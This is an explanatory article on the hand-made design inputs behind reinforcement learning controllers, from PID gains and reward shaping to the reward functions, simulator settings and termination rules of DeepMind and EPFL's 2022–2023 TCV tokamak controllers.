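# Hand-designed rewards and other expert engineering behind reinforcement learning controllers of physical apparatus

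## What a designer must specify before a controller can learn

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Researchers have used it to train controllers for physical apparatus, including particle accelerators, a gravitational-wave observatory and tokamaks, which are ring-shaped vessels that hold hot plasma in magnetic fields for fusion research. Stating a goal precisely enough for an algorithm takes real work, although researchers often describe the process simply as the designer stating a goal and the algorithm finding the control law. Control engineers were doing a version of this work long before anyone trained a neural network.

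### Cruise control and the three gains

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a desired value and acts on the difference. Caltech's *Cruise control* page describes a familiar example, in which the system senses a car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver set, and speeds up or slows the car accordingly. Engineers call the physical system under control, here the car, the plant. The speedometer is the sensor, the difference between the set speed and the measured speed is the error, and the throttle is the actuator.

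Most industrial controllers turn the error into a command by one formula, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, which found PID in 97% of the regulatory ones. The formula is

$$u = k_p\, e + k_i \int_0^t e\, d\tau + k_d \frac{de}{dt},$$

where $e$ is the error, $u$ is the command to the actuator, and the three $k$'s are gains, numbers that an engineer sets.

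The proportional gain $k_p$ responds to the present error. On its own it leaves a lasting error, because a throttle that opens in proportion to the error would close if the error reached zero. For a test process with three lags in a row, Åström and Murray compute a lasting error of 50% at a gain of 1, 33% at 2 and 17% at 5; at 8 the loop becomes unstable. The integral gain $k_i$ responds to the accumulated error, which keeps changing as long as any error remains, so the loop can settle only where the error is zero. Too much integral gain makes the loop oscillate. The derivative gain $k_d$ responds to the error's rate of change, in effect extrapolating the error a short way ahead. It damps oscillation but amplifies sensor noise, and many engineers leave it out.

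How does anyone pick the gains? Ziegler and Nichols published a recipe in the 1940s: raise the proportional gain until the loop oscillates, note that critical gain and the period of the oscillation, and take fixed fractions of each. Åström and Murray judge the resulting loops fragile. With a model of the plant, the engineer can calculate instead. Near 20 m/s their car obeys roughly

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -0.01\,v + 1.32\,u - 9.8\,\theta,$$

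with $v$ the deviation in speed, $u$ the deviation in throttle and $\theta$ the slope of the road. The designer chooses how quickly the loop should respond (a frequency $\omega$) and how strongly it should damp (a ratio $\zeta$), and algebra returns the gains. For $\zeta = 1$ and $\omega = 0.5$ they come out at $k_p \approx 0.75$ and $k_i \approx 0.19$. The gains are now computed, but $\omega$ and $\zeta$ are hand-set numbers in their place, a compromise between quick correction and abrupt throttle.

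Even this small controller needs an extra correction. On a 6° hill, the throttle reaches its limit but the integral keeps growing, so the throttle eases off much later than it could and the car overshoots its set speed. The standard remedy, anti-windup, feeds the part of the command that exceeds the throttle's limit back into the integral through one more gain.

### Weights in place of gains

The linear-quadratic regulator comes closer to stating a goal. The designer writes a cost,

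$$J = \int_0^\infty \left( x^\top Q\, x + u^\top R\, u \right) dt,$$

in which $x$ lists the deviations of the plant's state from where it should be, $u$ lists the control commands, and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ weight state error and control effort. For a plant with linear dynamics, solving one matrix equation yields the feedback law $u = -Kx$ that makes $J$ as small as possible. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Linear Quadratic Regulator* call optimal control "an automated design procedure" in which only the figure of merit remains to decide. Put "reward" for "figure of merit" and the remark would pass in an RL paper.

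A common starting point for choosing the weights, Bryson's rule, sets each one to one over the square of the largest deviation the designer will accept. If the designer of the car's controller accepts deviations of 1 m/s in speed and half the throttle range, then $Q = 1$, $R = 4$, and the optimal gain is about 0.49. If the designer tolerates only 0.5 m/s, $Q$ becomes 4 and the gain doubles to 0.99. Each controller is optimal for its own cost. Neither has an integral term, so on a steady 4° hill the car with the first controller would settle about 1 m/s below its set speed. To remove this error, the designer adds the accumulated error to $x$, with its own weight, and adjusts by trial and error from there. The textbook author Hespanha tells students to treat the quantities in the cost as design parameters, since the available sensors usually determine what the controller can measure, but the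 designer chooses what it should keep small.

Choosing the weights $Q$ and $R$ is a simple form of reward design. The designer decides which quantities to score and how heavily to weight each error relative to the others, looks at the resulting behaviour, and adjusts the weights. This is easier than reward design in RL because the cost always has the same quadratic form and new weights give a new controller almost at once. In RL, the score can be any formula, and every change to it requires another training run. Loop shaping, in which the engineer specifies the loop's response frequency by frequency, requires a different set of choices made by hand.

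### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In RL the controller is a policy, a function (usually a small neural network) that receives an observation and returns an action. For the car, the observation might be the current speed, the set speed and the last throttle position, and the action a new throttle position. After each step a reward function returns a number. A run of steps from a starting state to an end is an episode; *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) treats the distribution of starting states and the rule for ending as parts of the task, which people lay over the fixed laws of the simulated world. The training algorithm plays many episodes and shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. Its objective is

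$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r_t \right],$$

the expected sum of rewards under policy $\pi$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later.

The designer must also choose the discount factor, $\gamma$. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained simulated walking figures with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a policy that acts 60 times a second. A reward 100 steps ahead, less than two seconds away, is then discounted to 37% of its value. On a plant with a slower control rate, the same $\gamma$ would give that weight to rewards much further in the future.

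The objective assumes the reward hypothesis, which Abel and Herrmann (2025) present in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Edinburgh. The hypothesis is that maximising the expected total of a single number can capture whatever we mean by a goal. Even if it is true, the designer still has to work out what that number should be. The linear-quadratic cost with its sign reversed is one candidate, but it is seldom enough for a machine with dozens of sensors and several things that can go wrong at once.

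### Reward shaping, and when it is harmless

The purest reward, given only for success, is often useless for training because a policy that starts out acting at random may never succeed and so never receive a signal to learn from. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. These additions can change which behaviour receives the most reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell found in 1999 a form of addition that does not. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number, a potential, to each state $s$. On every move from $s$ to $s'$, add

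$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. The optimal policy stays the same. The reason is a cancellation. Over an episode the discounted additions form a chain in which each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels the $-\Phi$ of the next step, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting state (with the potential of any final state set to zero). Every policy that starts in the same place gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking cannot change.

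A task has three states, A, B and a goal G, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. From A the agent can move only to B. From B it can return to A or move to G, which ends the episode and gives the only reward, 10. Moving straight from B to G is worth 10, while returning to A once first is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 8.1$, so the best policy moves straight to G. To encourage progress, a designer could add a bonus for each move from A to B. Alternatively, the designer could set $\Phi(A) = 0$, $\Phi(B) = 5$ and $\Phi(G) = 0$, which adds 4.5 to the reward for moving from A to B and subtracts 5 from the reward for either move out of B.

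| Reward | Finish from B | Turn back once, then finish | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 10 | 8.1 | Finish |
| Bonus of 2 for A to B | 10 | 9.9 | Finish |
| Bonus of 3 for A to B | 10 | 10.8 | Turn back |
| Potential-based addition | 5 | 3.1 | Finish |

With the bonus of 3, the optimal policy exploits the reward by shuttling between A and B forever, never reaching the goal. The bonus of 2 is safe, but only by a margin of 0.1, which is hard to guess from the bonus alone. With the potential, the gap between the two choices is 1.9, the same as without shaping, and shuttling forever from A earns a total of zero.

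*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result to all changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies. In *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues define reward shaping as modification that does not alter the optimal policy. This definition fits potential-based shaping but little of what practitioners do. The 1999 theorem assumes that someone adds hints to a finished "true" reward, and most control problems have no such reward. The weighted terms for tracking error, actuator effort and smooth motion are the only statement of the goal, so changing a weight changes the goal. A penalty on effort depends on the action as well as the state, so in general no potential reproduces it. The theorem also covers only added terms, whereas designers sometimes multiply terms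 together or let the worst one dominate.

A constant bonus for staying upright can change what a controller learns. It would add the same sum to every policy in a task that never ended, and so would not change which is best, but when a fall ends the episode, the bonus rewards not falling. Reda and colleagues tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker. With 0, the walker pitched forward and did not discover a gait. With 5, it balanced but never took a step. The default of 1 worked best. Even a potential-based term guarantees only that the optimal policy stays the same, and a finite training run may not find that policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, describes designing and tuning rewards as often the main challenge in building an RL system.

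### The design inputs

The reward is only part of what a person specifies. A design input is any choice that an expert makes by hand before or between training runs, and in a published controller there are seven kinds to look for:

- Reward components: which quantities earn a score, and how an error in each becomes a number.
- The combiner and weights: how the components merge into one reward, whether by a weighted sum, as with $Q$ and $R$, or by some other formula.
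- Schedules and starting states: how the reward or the task changes as training proceeds, and where episodes begin. Reda and colleagues trained their walker from nearly identical poses and then tested it from poses spread over 30% of its joint range. It scored 644, against 2,359 for a walker that had trained on that spread.
- Observations: which signals reach the policy, and in what form. A cruise controller that receives the slope of the road faces an easier problem than one that has to infer it from lost speed.
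- Action limits: what the policy may command, how far and how fast, and whether a conventional controller sits between it and the actuator. In earlier experiments that Reda and colleagues review, simulated figures failed to walk at all once their torque limits fell below a threshold.
- Terminations: what ends an episode early, and at what cost in reward.
- Simulator settings: the physics, the noise and delays, the control rate, and the ranges over which uncertain parameters vary between runs. The control rate alone can matter a good deal; Reda and colleagues got the best results from one figure when it chose a new action at every step, and from another when it held each action for three or four.

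Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, tested the effect of several of these inputs on three simulated robots from a widely used benchmark suite. They replaced one hand-made choice at a time with a plain default, retrained, and scored every policy in the same plain environment. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score for the four-legged robot is near zero.

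| Hand-made choice removed | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Action design | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Observation design | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | not tested | −2,516 |

For the humanoid, the reward mattered less than the observations, the actions or the termination rule, although the reward is what people usually worry about. How much each input mattered varied by robot and task. Park and colleagues write that early termination helped on all three robots, but their scores for the four-legged robot barely differ with and without it, and the robot hand did far worse with it when the goals varied. These are single scores without error bars from simulated robots, so they are weak evidence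 of how much any one input matters on a tokamak, but they do make it hard to treat the reward as the whole design.

The inputs also interact. When Park and colleagues improved one kind of choice at a time, starting from the plain environment and drawing on the human designers' solutions, the search got stuck at settings that could be improved only by changing two to four kinds at once. A person tuning one thing at a time can get stuck in the same way, and papers seldom report the time lost. Park and colleagues complain that many papers describe the final training environment but give no repeatable procedure for arriving at it. They also observe that practitioners mostly leave the learning algorithm at its default settings and spend their effort on the environment.

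## The 2022 tokamak controller on TCV and everything its designers specified

In February 2022 the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, reported an RL controller that had run a tokamak. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in a simulator and then ran it unchanged on the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), EPFL's research machine. They present the approach as a move away from engineering-driven control and towards optimising objectives that an operator specifies. DeepMind (2022) announced it as the first deep RL system (one whose learned function is a neural network) to discover autonomously how to control a tokamak's coils. Other groups have since used the same approach. In *Advanced magnetic plasma control enabled by reinforcement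 learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues report a policy for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, that also converts magnetic sensor readings directly into actuator commands.

The TCV paper's long methods section and later talks by two of its authors together describe hand-made choices of all seven kinds listed in the previous section.

### The plasma and its coils

A tokamak heats a gas until its atoms break up into a plasma of ions and electrons. A magnetic field has to keep the plasma off the wall, because contact would cool it and could damage the vessel. The plasma forms a ring and carries a large electric current of its own. On TCV the ring has a radius of 0.88 m, and the vessel's cross-section is 1.5 m tall and about half a metre wide. The plasma is nearly the same all the way round the ring, so control engineers mostly work with that cross-section.

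TCV's controller commands 19 coil circuits. Two, the ohmic circuits, work like one side of a transformer. Changing their current induces a voltage around the ring, which drives the plasma current. Sixteen more, eight on the inner side of the ring and eight on the outer, push and pull the plasma into place. The last sits inside the vessel and makes fast corrections to the plasma's vertical position.

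Field lines in the plasma lie on nested surfaces. The outermost closed one, the last closed flux surface, marks the plasma's edge and appears in the slice as a closed curve. This curve touches the wall in a limited plasma, while in a diverted plasma it passes through an X-point, where the magnetic field's component in the slice is zero and the curve crosses itself. Two legs run from the X-point to the wall, carrying the exhaust of escaping heat and particles. Physicists describe the curve by its elongation (height divided by width) and its triangularity (how far the top and bottom lean towards the centre of the ring, with negative values for leaning outwards). They study many shapes because shape affects how well the plasma holds its heat and where the exhaust lands. A snowflake plasma, for instance, has two X-points close together, which spreads the exhaust over more places.

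Elongated plasmas hold heat better but are hard to keep still. Coils above and below stretch the plasma by pulling on it, so if it drifts up a little, the upper pull grows, the lower one weakens, and the drift speeds up. Degrave and colleagues estimate that this instability grows at 150 Hz at an elongation of 1.44 and 1.4 kHz at 1.9. If these are exponential growth rates, as is usual, a small displacement at the higher elongation grows by a factor of 2.7 every 0.7 ms. A controller that acts 10,000 times a second gets about seven steps in that time. If control fails, the plasma hits the wall and its current collapses, which physicists call a disruption.

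### The chain of controllers that the policy replaced

Engineers normally break this problem into parts. Before the experiment, they solve an inverse problem to find the coil currents that would produce the shape the physicists want. These currents become feedforward commands, which the coils follow regardless of sensor readings. Feedback then corrects the remaining error. One PID loop stabilises the vertical position, another controls the radial position and a third controls the plasma current. The engineer picks a combination of coils for each loop and tries to keep the loops from disturbing one another. Tracey (2023), in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a talk on the TCV work, calls them "hopefully orthogonal".

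An outer loop controls the plasma's shape by comparing its edge with the target and adjusting the feedforward currents. No sensor measures the edge directly, so a program reconstructs it during the discharge. The program searches for the distribution of current inside the plasma that balances the pressure and magnetic forces and best fits the magnetic measurements. Felici (2022) says in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* that modern solvers routinely do this in under a millisecond.

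All of these controllers are designed from a linearised model of the plasma, which is accurate only near one operating point, so the engineer also has to schedule different gains for different stages of the discharge. Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check* describes the control as effective, but only with significant effort, and Degrave and colleagues say this effort must be repeated whenever the target configuration changes.

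### One network from sensors to voltages

The policy on TCV is a single neural network that receives 92 measurements every 0.1 ms: 34 from wire loops that sense magnetic flux, 38 from probes that sense the local field, 19 coil currents, and the difference between the currents in the two ohmic circuits. The designers supplied this difference even though the network could compute it by subtraction. The policy also receives the targets for that moment, and it returns 19 voltages, one for each coil circuit, with no conventional controller in between. The designers give it no reconstructed shape or error signals, so it has to infer what it needs from the raw measurements.

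The designers write the targets in advance as a timetable, and the algorithm has to find the voltages to meet them. The team either generated the points that define the plasma's shape with an existing plasma-shape program or specified them by hand, and a script converts them to 32 evenly spaced points along the edge. Between the times in the timetable, the targets change linearly. In the basic test, the policy had to take over at 0.0872 s and hold the plasma current at −110 kA, ramp it to −150 kA, stretch the plasma from an elongation of 1.24 to 1.44, shift it vertically by 10 cm, divert it through an X-point, and then reverse these changes and ramp the current down to −70 kA.

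TCV's control system leaves 50 µs of each 100 µs cycle for the controller, which limits the policy to a small network of four layers and 266,280 parameters. During training, a second network, the critic, predicts future reward to guide changes to the policy. The critic never runs on the machine, so it can be larger, and the designers gave it a memory of earlier steps. Felici reports that training succeeded only with this kind of critic. Degrave and colleagues tried critics without memory, with up to 3.4 million parameters, but none matched the 0.7-million-parameter critic with memory. This case is an exception to Park and colleagues' observation that practitioners mostly leave the learning algorithm at its defaults.

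### From errors to a score

At each time step, the reward function converts the difference between each objective's simulated value and its target into a quality between 0 and 1. A combiner then merges these qualities into one number, also between 0 and 1. The designers scaled this number so that one second of perfect control earns 100 points, or 0.01 per step at 10,000 steps a second.

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, a follow-up by largely the same team, write out one such conversion and give the 2022 default values for plasma shape. After some algebra it becomes

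$$q(e) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1 + 19^{z}}\right), \qquad z = \frac{e - e_{\text{good}}}{e_{\text{bad}} - e_{\text{good}}},$$

where $e$ is the distance between the plasma's edge and its target, $e_{\text{good}}$ is 0.5 cm and $e_{\text{bad}}$ is 5 cm. An error of 0.5 cm or less earns full marks. An error of 1 cm earns 0.84, 2 cm earns 0.55, 5 cm earns 0.10, and 10 cm earns 0.004. Unlike the quadratic cost of a linear-quadratic regulator, this curve is flat at both ends. Below half a centimetre the policy gains nothing by improving, and far beyond 5 cm an improvement barely registers. Two hand-set numbers therefore determine how accurate a policy has any incentive to become, and how bad it can be at the start of training and still get a useful signal.

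The designers first combine the 32 edge errors into one score for shape, then combine that with the scores for everything else. Both steps use a weighted smooth maximum or a weighted geometric mean. Unlike a plain average, these give the policy more to gain from improving whatever it does worst. This matters because a good plasma current is no use if the plasma is in the wrong place. Suppose the current scores 0.9 and the shape 0.1. The average is 0.5, and it rises by 0.05 if either score improves by 0.1. The geometric mean is 0.3, and it rises to 0.42 if the shape improves by 0.1, but only to 0.32 if the current does.

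### Eighteen kinds of component

Felici's slides list the components from which the team assembled its rewards. There are eighteen.

| What it scores | Number | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma current and position | 2 | Plasma current; radial and vertical position of the plasma's centre |
| Shape of the edge | 5 | Distance from the target points to the edge; difference in magnetic flux at those points; elongation; triangularity; half-width |
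| Contact with the wall | 2 | Whether the plasma is limited or diverted; distance between the actual and target contact point |
| X-points and legs | 6 | Number of X-points; their distance from the targets; distance of unwanted X-points from the edge; flux gradient at the target; flux at the target; flux along the legs |
| Coils and power supplies | 3 | Currents in the shaping coils; difference between the ohmic currents; voltages beyond the limits |

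A physicist would recognise most of these components as goals, but the six for X-points and legs look more like the product of accumulated experience. The distance component counts only X-points within 20 cm of a target, so it probably gives the policy little to learn from early in training, when no X-point is nearby. The flux gradient has a value everywhere in the vessel and falls to zero where an X-point forms, so it can guide the policy towards making one. This may be why the designers scored the same feature in several ways, though the slides do not include this explanation.

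The reward components for coils and power supplies come from knowledge of the hardware. On TCV, a coil's power supply can get stuck when its current changes sign if the controller requests too low a voltage. The supply then delivers no current for a while, which can make the plasma unstable. The team marked coil currents near zero as undesirable during training, and the policy learned to raise the voltage as the current crossed zero. This is evidence, as Degrave and colleagues say, that a policy can cope with awkward hardware, but someone had to know about the fault and account for it in training.

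For their own tests, Tracey and colleagues took four components from the 2022 reward for an elongated plasma: plasma current, shaping-coil currents, ohmic currents and shape. If each component has a good value, a bad value and a weight, the reward needs twelve numbers, not counting the settings of the combiners. The proportional-integral controller for the car in the previous section had two gains, but it also had only one actuator and one controlled variable. In their paper's extended data, Degrave and colleagues list the exact reward definitions for every experiment, and they released the code that computes them, which is more than many papers disclose.

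### The minimal reward and the low-elongation plasma

Degrave and colleagues write that a well-designed reward will be "minimally specified", to give the algorithm as much freedom as possible. In one experiment that came close to this ideal, the designers specified only the plasma's position and current and left its shape open. The reward covered neither stability nor elongation, but the policy, as a control engineer might well do, produced a plasma of low elongation, which does not suffer from the vertical instability.

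Elongated plasmas are harder to control, but physicists make them because elongation improves confinement. An experimenter who wants one has to specify it in the reward, and the controller must then handle the instability that elongation brings. In general, a designer can leave out of the reward only what the simulated physics produces without being rewarded, or what nobody minds losing. Tracey's list for shape control consists of matching the outline, the active X-point (the one that sets the plasma's edge), any other X-points, the legs and the plasma current, while keeping the ohmic currents stable. That reward is minimal only in the sense that shape control needs every item.

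The list also took time to write. Tracey presents the reward as a progression through three goals: keep the plasma alive, stabilise its location, and control its shape. The slide for the first goal shows two discharges (shots), one labelled 0.024 s and a later one labelled 0.55 s. The shot that illustrates position control is numbered about 4,000 higher than the first of these on TCV's counter. Most of the shots in between must have belonged to other projects, so the gap is some indication of elapsed time but little indication of the number of attempts. Another slide reports that deployment "mostly just worked!" and, directly below, that stability took iterations on the reward design. Felici mentions "some trial-and error", after which the team found one reward function that worked for most cases.

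That last remark is the best support for the paper's claim about effort. Degrave and colleagues say that they used one training set-up to demonstrate different plasma shapes, with only minor adjustments to the reward, so most of the trial and error may have been needed only once. Neither talk says how many versions the team tried or how long it spent on them, so the total effort is unknown.

### Terminations and the simulator

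When a simulated discharge breaks one of the designers' rules, the training episode ends early and the policy receives a large negative reward. Felici's examples of violations are coil currents beyond their limits, a plasma too far from its target, and a failure to solve the simulation's equations. The paper adds a limit on the edge safety factor, which is the number of times a field line at the plasma's edge travels the long way round the ring for each turn the short way. Plasmas tend to disrupt when this value is too low.

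The designers also used rewards and termination rules to keep the policy away from conditions they knew the simulator models badly, a practice they call "learned-region avoidance". Without it, the algorithm could have settled on a strategy that works only because the simulation is wrong, and the score would not have shown the mistake.

The simulator, FGE, solves the circuit equations for the coils, the vessel and the plasma current together with the balance of forces in the plasma. It does not model how heat and current spread inside the plasma. Two adjustable parameters represent that physics in simplified form: the plasma's normalised pressure and the safety factor at its centre, which controls how sharply the current peaks in the middle. A third parameter is the plasma's electrical resistance. Nobody knows these values before a discharge, so the designers used parameter randomisation.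 At the start of each episode, they drew all three at random from ranges identified in TCV data, held them constant until the end, and hid them from the policy. To score well across episodes, the policy has to work with every combination. Felici says this randomisation was needed to make the controller robust.

The team fitted the rest of the signal path to the machine in the same way. They identified the delay and noise of the sensors from a quiet phase of past discharges. They modelled the power supplies with a fixed delay and a fixed voltage offset, both identified from data, plus an offset that changed at random between episodes. The policy acts on the measurements from the previous step, as it would on the machine, and the simulator advances five small steps for each decision. In the talk on the project, Tracey lists simulator upgrades among what the team needed for a successful agent,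 and says the simulator depends on plasma physicists, tokamak engineers and modellers.

The discount factor was 0.99, the same value Reda and colleagues used for their simulated walkers. The TCV controller made 10,000 decisions a second, so a reward 10 ms (100 steps) ahead counted for only 37% of its full value. This suits an instability that develops within milliseconds, but it does little to reward early preparation for a change of shape later in the discharge.

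Tracey and colleagues report that simulating a one-second discharge took about five hours on one processor core, even after a change that had made the simulator two to three times faster. For the 2022 work, the team ran 5,000 simulators in parallel, generally for one to three days per policy, or between 14 and 41 years of simulator time. They also found that, on a basic task, training with far fewer simulators reached similar performance but took moderately longer.

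The experiments still used parts of the classical control chain. A traditional controller forms the plasma and holds its position and current until the policy takes over. Each training episode starts from the plasma state at that handover, which the team reconstructed from an earlier experiment with an equilibrium code. The policy does not need such a code during the discharge, but the team used it again afterwards to measure how well the policy had done. Degrave and colleagues expect the method to carry over to other tokamaks with a few modifications. Each new machine would need a description of its coils, vessel, sensors and power supplies, ranges for the uncertain plasma parameters, revised rewards and targets, and an existing controller to start the plasma. They say a machine that cannot tolerate disruptions should also have a fallback controller or an interlock, because penalties in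 training do not guarantee that the policy will avoid disruptions on the machine.

### The settings for two plasmas at once

The most unusual experiment kept two separate plasmas, called droplets, in the vessel at the same time. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably do this too, but only after a great deal of work on feedforward currents, real-time estimators and gains. With RL, they write, they simply changed the simulated state at handover and defined a reward for keeping each droplet in place while its current rose. They set no target for the droplets' shapes, so the policy could alter them as the currents grew.

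The methods section lists more changes. The simulator treated the plasma as having no pressure, which made the equations easier to solve. The designers switched off the fast coil inside the vessel, in simulation and in the experiment, because they judged that these plasmas did not need it. They used an older model of how the plasma current evolves, designed for steady conditions, with the plasma's conductivity as its free parameter. They also randomised the starting currents in the ohmic coils and gave the two droplets different conductivities, drawing the difference between them from one random distribution and their overall level from another. Episodes lasted 0.2 s instead of the usual 1 s.

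The policy held both droplets for the full 200 ms and raised their currents to the same target. Each change was small for a team that already had the simulator and understood it well, so "simply" may fairly describe their experience of the work. A newcomer would have had to know that each change was needed, or at least harmless.

### Accuracy on the machine, and the lasting error

For the basic test, Degrave and colleagues thought a reasonable goal was to keep the plasma current within 5 kA of its target and the shape within 2 cm. The table gives the root-mean-square errors they measured on TCV, without any retuning on the machine.

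| Experiment | Target | Current error (kA) | Shape error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | The timetable of ramps, shift and X-point | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| High elongation | Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Heated plasma | Shape proposed for ITER, the international reactor project, with beam heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Negative triangularity | Triangularity of −0.8, X-points at both corners | 3.5 | 1.3 |
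| Snowflake | Two X-points, moved from 34 cm to 6.6 cm apart | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Every figure in the table is within the accuracy the team aimed for. The policy was less precise with the snowflake's X-points, which it tracked with an error of 3.7 cm. Small differences between the shape errors mean little, because the reconstruction used to calculate them agrees with a visual estimate of the plasma edge only to about 1 cm. Each figure also comes from a single discharge. The team reports one repeat, a run of the heated-plasma experiment without the heating, which gave similar results up to the moment when the heating would have started. The paper doesn't compare the policy with a conventional controller on the same targets, so the results show that the policy was accurate enough for useful experiments but not whether it was more accurate than the control chain it replaced.

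Some quantities settled slightly off target and stayed there. Degrave and colleagues mention this for elongation, and Tracey and colleagues describe a significant bias in the plasma current. A classical controller would remove such an error with its integral term. The TCV policy has no memory, so its commands depend only on its inputs at that moment, and the designers had not included an accumulated error among them. Degrave and colleagues suggested giving the policy a memory, but warned that it might then learn quirks of the simulator and transfer less well to TCV. In 2023, Tracey and colleagues instead added a hand-designed input, the average error in plasma current, which is similar to the integral term in a PID loop.

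## Experiments on the reward itself, TCV 2023

The averaged current error was one of several changes that Tracey and colleagues tried after the 2022 experiments, and most of the others concerned the reward. They list three drawbacks of their method: it is hard to write one reward that a policy can learn from and that also makes it accurate, some quantities settle off target, and training takes too long. They kept the 2022 setup and measured the effect of changing particular parts. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Fusion Engineering and Design* in January 2024.

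The experiments used three tasks. In the holding task, the policy takes over a plain plasma of low elongation and keeps its shape and −120 kA current steady for one second. The showcase task is the basic test of 2022, with its ramps, vertical shift and X-point. In the snowflake task, the policy forms two X-points far apart and then brings them together. Two training runs with identical settings can produce quite different policies, so the team trained five policies for each version of the reward. The ± figures below are 95% confidence intervals over the five runs.

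### Two reference values and an exponent

The reward still scores each error by a "good" value, which earns 1, and a "bad" value, which earns 0.1. Tracey and colleagues merge the component scores with a function they call SmoothMax:

$$\text{SmoothMax} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, x_i\, e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i\, e^{\alpha x_i}},$$

where the $x_i$ are the component scores, the $w_i$ are weights and $\alpha$ is a number that the designer picks. This is a weighted average in which a component's share depends on its own score. With a negative $\alpha$ the lowest scores get the largest shares, so in this reward SmoothMax works as a soft minimum, despite its name.

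Suppose three components with equal weights score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the plain mean, 0.67. At $\alpha = -1$ it gives 0.55, at $-5$ it gives 0.24, and at $-10$ it gives 0.20, the score of the worst component. Tracey and colleagues rule out a positive $\alpha$ because it would favour whatever the policy already does well.

At $\alpha = -5$, raising the worst component from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts the reward from 0.24 to 0.35. Raising one of the good components from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers the reward slightly, from 0.240 to 0.234, because the improved component loses some of its small weight to the poor one. Tracey and colleagues say that a strongly negative $\alpha$ removes the incentive to improve the other components, and in this example it even slightly penalises improving one. This matters for exploration (the policy's trial-and-error search for better behaviour) because,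 as they also point out, the components of a plasma reward mostly help one another. A policy that gets better at shaping the edge may discover how to form an X-point.

Other groups have reused parts of this reward design. *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logistic curve for the plasma current on a compact tokamak owned by the Chinese company ENN. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) uses a smooth maximum to combine the errors in its reward.

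### A stricter reward for holding still

For the holding task, the team compared the 2022 values for shape (good 0.5 cm, bad 5 cm) with a stricter pair (good 0, bad 2.5 cm). The formula gives these scores:

| Shape error | Default reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2 cm | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |

The strict reward still increases as the policy removes the last two millimetres of error, but a policy that is 5 cm off gets almost no reward and almost no indication of which way to improve.

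The team also tried a reward schedule meant to be forgiving early in training and demanding later. It kept the good value at 0 and lowered the bad value from 10 cm to 2.5 cm over six million policy updates, roughly the first 60% of training.

| Reward in the holding task | Shape error (cm) | Current error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.567 ± 0.221 | 0.353 ± 0.221 |
| Strict throughout | 0.201 ± 0.057 | 0.238 ± 0.076 |
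| Gradually stricter | 0.490 ± 0.196 | 0.450 ± 0.321 |

The strict reward cut the shape error by 65%, with no sign of worse control of the current. The default policies' average error was 0.567 cm, and their reward stops rising once the error falls to 0.5 cm, so they may have stopped improving because they had almost no more reward to gain. Tracey and colleagues say the strict reward worked because the task is easy. The plasma starts where it should stay, so the policy never has to find the region where the reward is high.

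The schedule barely beat the default, and the difference is well within the spread. Tracey and colleagues suggest that changing the reward disrupts the critic, the network that predicts future reward during training. The same plasma state is suddenly worth a different amount, so the critic has to revise its predictions while the policy is relying on them. The training algorithm also learns from a store of past experience, and the team did not recompute the old scores in it, so the critic learned for a while from a mixture of old and new ones. Finally, the algorithm tries fewer random variations as training goes on, which leaves the policy least able to adapt when the reward is strictest. The team ran no experiment to separate these hypotheses. The reward stayed fixed for the last 40% of training, but these policies still did not catch up with those trained on the strict reward from the beginning.

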